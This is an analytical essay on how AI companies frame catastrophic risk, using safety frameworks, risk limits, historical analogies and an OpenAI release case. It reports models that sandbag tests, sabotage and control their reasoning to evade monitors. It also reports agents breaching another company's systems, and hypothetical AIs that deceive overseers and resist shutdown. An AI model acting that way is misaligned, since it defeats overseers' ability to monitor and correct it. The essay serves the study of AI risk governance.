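# How frontier AI companies describe the chance of catastrophe: as a controllable risk or as a gamble

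## What AI companies publish about catastrophe, and for whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and do research, among other tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are among the best known, and all five have published documents on how their technology could contribute to a catastrophe and what they intend to do about it.

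Most of the harms in question involve people misusing AI or losing control of it. People could use an AI model to help them make biological or chemical weapons, or to cripple critical infrastructure with cyberattacks. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from Axios, describes one version of the fear of losing control, in which a sufficiently autonomous system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists being shut down. Automated research is another worry, because AI systems that improve other AI systems could move faster than anyone can follow and become too capable for their makers to control.

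There is no agreed threshold for what counts as "catastrophic". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and follows no particular statute. Some laws, including California's, set specific thresholds, so two documents can use the same phrase but cover different events.

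### The documents and their readers

| Document | Main readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Regulators, researchers, other developers, the company's own staff | Set out in advance how the company will find, assess and limit catastrophic risks |
| System card | Customers and researchers | Describe one model at its release, with test results and limitations |
| Risk report | Outside evaluators, policymakers, the interested public | Judge how much catastrophic risk the company's models and practices pose |
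| Executive essay or interview | The general public | Argue for a view of where AI is going and what the company should do |
| Statement to lawmakers | Legislators and their staff | Answer questions and influence legislation |
| Securities filing | Investors | Disclose what could harm the company or the people who buy its shares |

The risk report is the newest of these. Anthropic tried out the form in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the danger from models that the company had already deployed. In February 2026 it issued the first report under its safety framework, and it expects to publish another every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a risk report covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff can use and the security measures around them. For each danger,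 it gives the marginal risk, which Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the absolute risk, which Anthropic defines as the level the world would face if every developer had models and practices like its own.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that these reports also explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead with development and release. They wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. A large share of the public examples of how companies reason about catastrophe comes from Anthropic, partly because it publishes more that critics can quote.

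Few members of the public will read a risk report in full. The February one runs to more than 100 pages, and in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, the discussion of misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) takes up more than 60. Specialists do read them, on terms the company sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment discussion for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR, which expects different terms in future, says it changed none of its conclusions during the process.

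Executives address a far larger audience and don't have to follow a fixed method or cover every hazard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the imminent dangers of AI in early 2026. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) discussed it alongside a company risk assessment from about the same time, in which Anthropic looked mainly at harmful actions that models might take by themselves and judged the risk low but not negligible. Employees also speak publicly, sometimes against the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios.

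Companies make statements to lawmakers in testimony at hearings or in written replies to letters. The lawmakers choose the questions, sometimes after something has gone wrong, so a company may have to discuss matters it would not have raised itself.

A securities filing serves a narrower legal purpose. A company that offers shares to the public publishes a prospectus, which includes warnings about what could damage the business. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026). Before the listing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) quoted one of the company's warnings in its headline. Another warning, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms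 From Runaway AI* (2026), was that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

### How a safety framework works

Most of the other documents rely on the safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the framework's core as a set of "if-then commitments". The company commits to taking a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability.

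For biological weapons, the company first defines a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could meaningfully help novices create and use one. It then tests the model with questions and tasks, including red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get forbidden help from it. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as tighter security, limits on access and real-time monitoring of what users do. Frameworks commonly then call for assessing the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, hold it back or, under some frameworks, stop developing it.

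A threshold is useless if the tests miss the ability it covers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Tests can also be inconclusive. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The last step, judging how much residual risk is acceptable, is the least mechanical. The frameworks typically give no number for it, unlike the approaches used in aviation or nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to validate a developer's judgement before release. A procedure that looks like engineering throughout can therefore end in a decision based on the company's own sense of what is tolerable.

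Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar documents, under names such as Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind). Governments had encouraged this, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks. Williams and Freund trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to these documents. In some places, the law now covers what companies first promised voluntarily. The voluntary and legal versions can differ, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its statutory obligations.

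### What framing means

Framing is the way a description influences how people understand a matter and what they choose to do about it. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used the term "decision frame" for a person's conception of the available acts, their possible outcomes and the probability that each act leads to each outcome. They wrote that the frame depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the norms and habits of the person deciding.

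Their best-known demonstration involves an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. They asked 152 students to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose the certain option and 28% chose the gamble.

Another 155 students faced the same choice, described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble.

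The two versions of the problem differed only in wording. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 also saves 200 on average. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people often avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

This is equivalence framing, which presents the same facts in other words. Numbers can often be reframed this way. *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, a text on political communication, gives the example of a poverty figure stated per day or per year. Similarly, a 1% chance of disaster each year is a little under 10% over a decade, which sounds considerably worse.

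Tversky and Kahneman also describe an unpublished experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein that is closer to how companies write about safety. It used a hypothetical vaccine that cut the probability of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when told that it worked in half of all cases than when told that it fully protected against one of two equally likely virus strains. A safety framework also describes protection hazard by hazard. Readers may well find that more reassuring than a statement about total risk, though an experiment on vaccines cannot establish this.

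Company documents about catastrophe seldom allow such a clean comparison. They usually differ by emphasis framing, in which writers emphasize different facts or arguments rather than reword the same ones. A company's risk report may focus on test results and the monitoring of present models, while its prospectus focuses on the possibility that safety measures will fall behind, and both may be accurate.

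The effect of emphasis framing on an audience is much harder to establish. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, point out that when two messages differ in content, people may react differently because of the persuasive power or quality of one message, which an experimenter cannot easily separate from the effect of presentation. They think this confusion is serious enough that scholars should abandon the general label "framing" and say which type they mean. Comparing an AI company's prospectus with its risk report is harder still, because the two also differ in date, legal weight and readership. A legislator who finds the prospectus more alarming may be reacting to new information in it rather than to its framing.

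### A "very low" risk and a 25% chance

Descriptions of catastrophic risk can differ sharply within one company. In 2025 Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. In October of that year Bowman and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its deployed models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated three of four categories of catastrophic risk "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them. It rated the fourth, novel chemical and biological weapons, as low with substantial uncertainty.

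In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The new rating is still milder than the one most people would give a one-in-four chance of disaster.

The two kinds of statement do not strictly contradict each other. Amodei was talking about how AI turns out in general, while the reports cover Anthropic's current models and practices. But Anthropic is building towards that future and has to decide on each new model along the way. It is not obvious how the company can keep finding the risk low each time while its chief executive puts the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four.

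## The two framings defined and told apart

With its "very low" rating, Anthropic uses the controllable-risk framing, presenting catastrophe as a hazard that it can measure and keep at an acceptable level with safeguards. Amodei's 25% fits more easily with the gamble framing, in which a company describes AI development as a choice to accept a real, not fully controllable chance of catastrophe for an expected benefit.

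Companies rarely announce which framing they are using, and they often use both in one document. Five questions help to tell them apart.

| Question | Controllable-risk framing | Gamble framing |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the probability come from? | Tests, records and calculation | Somebody's judgement |
| Who controls the odds? | Mostly the company, through its safeguards | Partly rivals, luck or the technology itself |
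| What makes the risk acceptable? | It falls below a limit fixed beforehand | The expected benefits outweigh it |
| Who bears it, and did they agree? | The people exposed, whom the limit protects whether they agreed or not | The people exposed, who have no such protection, so their agreement matters more |
| What happens if safeguards fall short? | The company stops until they are adequate | The company may go on, because stopping has costs too |

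Real statements usually fall between these two pure forms. The answers about acceptability and stopping tend to be the most informative, because a company can run excellent tests and still go ahead whatever the results.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide to decision-making at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes three criteria that regulators use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. An equity-based criterion starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection and usually leads to a limit on the risk anyone may be exposed to. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of preventing the harm. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances.

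The controllable-risk framing relies on limits and good controls. The gamble framing applies cost-benefit reasoning to the whole enterprise. HSE says that fixed limits can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases, and that cost-benefit reasoning alone puts no upper bound on risk. It therefore sets an upper limit on risk and weighs costs and benefits below that limit.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, calls the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". The bet assumes that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front. Both assumptions are judgements, and the outcome depends heavily on what other companies do. Just afterwards, the document says that humanity needs to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes",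 though someone placing a bet cannot promise to avoid them.

### Small, unknown, imaginary and leftover risks

A risk can be small without being controlled. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites an estimate of one in 100 million a year for a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, but no one's safeguards keep the risk that low. British construction workers faced a risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). That risk was thousands of times higher, but employers had ways of reducing it, and HSE could count the deaths to see whether those measures worked.

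A small risk is not always acceptable either. Kent discussed a far-fetched scenario in which a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States created a form of matter that consumed the planet. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over ten years was below one in 50 million, and called this bound safe. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of exactly that size would mean 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The one in 50 million was only an upper bound, and the true risk was zero if the accepted physics is right, but the physicists had offered the bound as sufficient reassurance by itself.

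Kent also points out that the benefits of an experiment might justify its risk but cannot make the risk negligible, which is true well beyond colliders. A company that calls a risk negligible and then, when challenged, says it is worth taking has switched from one framing to the other.

Gambles also differ in how much the gambler knows about the odds. A roulette player can work them out from the number of pockets on the wheel. The economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for chances people can calculate, and "uncertainty" for those they can't. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the difference with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström can stipulate the 1% in a thought experiment, but no reliable estimate exists for the release of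 a new AI model. He thinks the lack of an estimate ought to make a developer more cautious than the driver.

People who think the danger is imaginary use neither framing, because both assume there is a real risk to control or bet on. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for example, called fears of existential risk "complete B.S." in a remark collected by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

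The two framings overlap in how they treat residual risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's risk reports to assess "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" and then explain whether the benefits justify it. HSE similarly describes risks in its middle, "tolerable" range as ones people put up with in return for benefits, as long as the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Any company that proceeds despite leftover risk is accepting a chance of harm for a benefit, so in that narrow sense every controlled risk contains a gamble. But it matters a good deal whether the company set a limit in advance and can show that the leftover risk is below it.

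### Certifying an airliner

Regulators treat flying much more like a controllable risk than a gamble, though it might seem to be a gamble too because it occasionally kills people who only wanted to get somewhere faster.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains why each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft is limited to one in a billion per flight hour. The objective is less than one accident per ten million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 such conditions and divide the total among them. The 100 is a round assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be one accident per million flight hours, ten times the objective.

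Even here, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, doesn't rely on numbers alone. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) states that its methods supplement the "engineering and operational judgment" on which any demonstration of safety rests. For some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability, because so many things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can work out the odds.

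A risk can therefore count as controlled, rather than as a gamble, even when assessing it takes judgement and some numbers are missing. Aircraft manufacturers have records of how parts fail and can add backups where needed. Passengers choose to fly, although people living under the flight path have less say. A manufacturer that cannot show compliance does not get its certificate. AI developers can copy much of this procedure, but they have no comparable record of failures, and each new model may behave in ways the last one did not.

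### Whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

By 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would later lead the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, had considered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might start fusion in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. For that to happen, fusing nuclei would have to release energy faster than the heated air lost it. According to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), calculations showed that even at 11 billion kelvin, far hotter than a bomb gets, fusing nitrogen would produce only a thousandth of the energy being lost.

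The test went ahead in July 1945, after Enrico Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether it would wipe out life on Earth. Three of the project's physicists wrote up the analysis in 1946. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Häggström takes this as evidence that the people in charge did not know the test was safe. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, always maintained that they did know. Kent largely agrees with Bethe about the physics and thinks the analysis refuted the danger fairly definitively.

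The story usually includes an estimate of the odds. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

There was probably no such calculation. Kent could find nothing in the physicists' analysis from which to derive a probability. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe had already rejected the figure in a letter published in the 1970s, which Yiu quotes: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the figure, since Compton seems never to have corrected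 Buck. The figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

In Buck's version, Compton's decision looks like a model of controlled risk because he has a calculated probability, a fixed limit and a willingness to stop. But no safeguard could have changed the odds, because the laws of physics already determined whether the air would burn. The scientists could only try to find out. Everyone on Earth was exposed, and almost nobody knew. Apart from the calculated probability, which is doubtful, the decision rested on a strong physical argument that a few people chose to trust on behalf of everyone else.

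They were right to trust it, but expert calculations about bombs were sometimes wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

The physicist Max Tegmark has since asked AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of superintelligent AI. PC Gamer reports that he puts it at 90%. His demand that companies show their reasoning is fair, but the name is unfortunate if Compton did invent his number, because a company could also meet the demand by inventing one.

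### Russian roulette

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, used a harsher comparison in February 2026. He said governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this a dereliction of duty (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

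On the five questions, this is the most critical version of the gamble framing. The players do not control the odds, and competition keeps them playing. The people at risk have not agreed to the gamble, whereas in ordinary Russian roulette the player risks his own life.

The comparison to Russian roulette works less well for the odds. One bullet in six chambers gives a known chance of about 17%, and nobody has a figure like that for AI. The comparison also leaves out the medical and economic progress that AI companies promise, since Russian roulette offers little beyond the thrill.

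The comparison to Russian roulette does show the danger of repetition. With a fresh spin each time, a player is more likely dead than alive after four pulls. Häggström makes the same point about AI using a number from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If companies treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below half after 35 releases, so a limit on the risk from each model doesn't limit the total risk. The calculation assumes that the releases are independent, which they probably aren't. Developers learn something about the next release from a harmless one, though perhaps not much if the next one is far more capable.

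### A 10% chance against Britain's safety limits

A departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. If the chance were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the ten years, the risk each year would be 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%, which is roughly 1 in 95 for each person alive.

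HSE's guide gives figures to compare it with.

| Risk of death for one person | Per year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from gas use in Great Britain, average for 1994–1999 | 1 in 1,510,000 |
| HSE's guideline for "broadly acceptable" risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| All causes, averaged over a lifetime | About 1 in 100 |
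| A 10% chance of extinction over ten years | About 1 in 95 |

The researcher's estimate is about a hundred times HSE's limit for the public. A risk that large would roughly double the average person's yearly chance of dying. HSE considers an activity above the limit unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, calls for action to reduce such a risk "almost irrespective of cost".

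HSE treats the limit as a guideline and says its figures "rarely bite" because most industries do much better and public concern usually forces action sooner. The figures also describe the risk to one person, and extinction is more than many separate deaths. HSE has another criterion for accidents that kill 50 people or more. It considers the risk intolerable if a single major industrial site is likely to cause such an accident more often than once in 5,000 years. The 10% estimate is about 50 times that frequency, for an event that would kill 160 million times as many people. But HSE designed this criterion for industrial installations and warns that it may not be valid for very different risks.

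A limit that takes full account of the number of deaths becomes extremely strict when the death toll is very large. Kent started from British policy on nuclear waste, which allows at most roughly a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. Scaled up to six billion people, the same policy would allow a yearly chance of extinction of about one in 10^15. Kent accepts that a cost-benefit analysis might find this too strict, and an AI developer probably could not demonstrate a risk that low. HSE's limit for individuals is therefore lenient by comparison, and the 10% estimate still exceeds it by a wide margin.

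The benefits are the most important thing missing from the comparison. HSE points out that electricity kills some people every year and saves many more. AI might do the same through medicine, but to offset an extra 1% risk of death a year within the same decade, it would have to prevent nearly all other deaths. Benefits that lasted for centuries could change the result, if people were willing to count them against the risk to those alive now.

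The 10% is also uncertain, because it is one researcher's judgement about something that has never happened, whereas HSE can check its figures for gas or construction against actual deaths. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) shows how unsettled informed opinion can be. Gowers, a Fields medallist, joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute partly because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. The risk would still be about ten times HSE's limit if the researcher's estimate were ten times too high, and about at the limit if it were a hundred times too high.

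The estimate also cannot be used to work out how much of the risk any single company is responsible for, because it covers AI as a whole. The risk would probably not be spread evenly over the ten years.

### Three companies' sentences

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them", a statement the Future of Life Institute quotes in its survey of company communications. This is the controllable-risk framing, in which the developer must be able to control a system before deploying it, whatever the benefits. OpenAI gives no probability of catastrophe and does not mention the consent of the people at risk. How strict the condition is depends largely on the word "robustly", which OpenAI does not define, and the condition applies only to deploying such a system, not to building one. OpenAI also says that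 meeting the condition will take more technical work.

Elon Musk, who had recently founded xAI, told US senators in September 2023 that there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". He was giving a judgement of the probability, and did not say there who controls the odds, what would make the chance acceptable or when a company should stop. Such a remark becomes part of the gamble framing when the speaker also gives a reason to keep building. On its own, it admits a danger without accepting it, and a campaigner for a ban on advanced AI could have said the same thing.

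Anthropic mixes the framings in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It calls the policy a framework for "managing catastrophic risks" and says it aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The probability comes from tests and expert judgement. Anthropic controls its own safeguards but says the overall risk depends on several developers. It refers to benefits and costs for "the world at large" but doesn't say how the world might agree to them.

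Anthropic promises that if safeguards fall short, it will delay a highly capable model as needed when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all of them have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also recommends standards for keeping catastrophic risk low across the industry, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

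HSE also mixes the two approaches, so mixing them is not a fault in itself. But HSE applies its limit first and weighs costs against benefits only for risks below that limit. Anthropic's policy has no unconditional limit on risk, so a large enough expected benefit could in principle justify any level of it.

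## How safety frameworks present catastrophe as a controllable risk

Safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which a developer must strengthen a model's safeguards, whereas HSE sets limits on how often people die. Companies consider the likelihood of harm mostly at the end, when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It applies to "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known threat, while a Critical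 one could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or make one without human help.

Under its safety framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High in capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

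OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside OpenAI's management and board has a vote.

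In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law. Under this framework, OpenAI deploys a model only if the residual risk is within "acceptable levels". The framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but gives no figures. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

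Other companies have used different standards. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes the February 2025 texts from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, but they do not speak for all of MIRI. The table compares the rules they quote with OpenAI's.

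| Framework | Standard for going ahead | Who decides | Probability | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chief executive or delegate; the board can overrule | None | No deployment at High; no further development at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels" | As above | Estimated, but no figure given | No deployment without further safeguards |
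| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The safety case is "adequate" | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | None | The response "may involve" pausing deployment or development |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model is below the critical threshold, or Meta can mitigate the risk | The rule names nobody | None | Meta stops development |
| xAI, draft of February 2025 | Benchmark results are "within stated thresholds" | The rule names nobody | None | The rule gives no consequence |

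A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind required one before general release, but said only that it might pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Meta made a firmer promise to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario Meta had already identified. In a first draft that it planned to replace within three months, xAI said safeguards were adequate "only if" the model's benchmark results were within the thresholds. Collman and colleagues point out that, under this wording, good results might not be enough.

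### Thresholds, safeguards and unnamed judges

Thresholds divide a gradual increase in danger into steps. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A model that needed a quarter of the time would not meet that test, though it would be nearly as worrying. Thresholds help staff know when to act, but a model just below one can look safer than it is.

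The tests are also less exact than the thresholds. OpenAI calls the test scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold "indicative", and its advisory group weighs them with other evidence. OpenAI treats the results of each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Even a perfect test of ability would not show how likely anyone is to use the model for harm.

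The word "safeguard" sounds reassuring, but it can describe a measure that many attackers can get past. OpenAI lists claims that its safeguards might support, including that malicious users "cannot use the model to cause the severe harm". Testing can show only that certain attackers failed with certain resources. The evidence OpenAI suggests is therefore more modest than the claim, and includes how often expert attackers succeed for a given amount of effort.

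"Sufficiently minimize" is also an odd phrase, because minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, while "sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier, at a point it doesn't specify. "Acceptable levels" leaves open who has to find them acceptable.

Safety frameworks often use passive verbs without saying who makes the judgment. Meta promised to stop if a model "is assessed to have reached" the critical threshold, and under OpenAI's 2026 document a model with acceptable risk "may be approved". Collman and colleagues added words to the companies' sentences to show who was judging. For example, they inserted "we assess to" before "pose" in Google DeepMind's description of its safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm".

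Those three words specify which models the safeguards cover. Google DeepMind could apply the safeguards only to models it recognised as dangerous, so a dangerous model that passed its tests would not have them. OpenAI states plainly who accepts the residual risk, but only in an appendix to its older framework.

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to deal with a possible Critical model for the first time. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

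On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI was already responding to an accident in which AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had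 not covered every run in which models used tools. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests that settled the question of Astra's abilities. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of an operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

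In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards minimised the risk enough to release Astra. Astra had refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also used separate systems to detect misuse, monitored Astra's actions and limited access to its most advanced abilities. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

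The evidence of danger is easier to interpret than the evidence of safety. A model that takes over a protected operating system clearly has a dangerous ability. A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but determined attackers can try many times, so the other protections matter a lot. The framework calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, a level of performance it must reach. *Path to Astra* gives no such level for refusals, so readers cannot tell whether 80% would have been too low.

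Monitoring had also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors inspect. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that this happened mostly under instruction and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company did not say how much the weaker monitoring added to the residual risk.

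It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It paused some work on Astra and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run under new security requirements on 28 August, four days before it formally classified Astra as Critical. On a strict reading, the halt should have been complete from 7 August. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found the model to be Critical and was specifying the safeguards as it went. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work.

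### How outside researchers judge the texts

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

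They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice in the group on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies scored especially badly on stating how much risk they would accept. A complete answer in the study gives both a probability and a severity, and every company scored below 25%. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company without a stated limit sets one implicitly through the safeguards it picks, which makes the limit hard for outsiders to examine. Astra's release is an example. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

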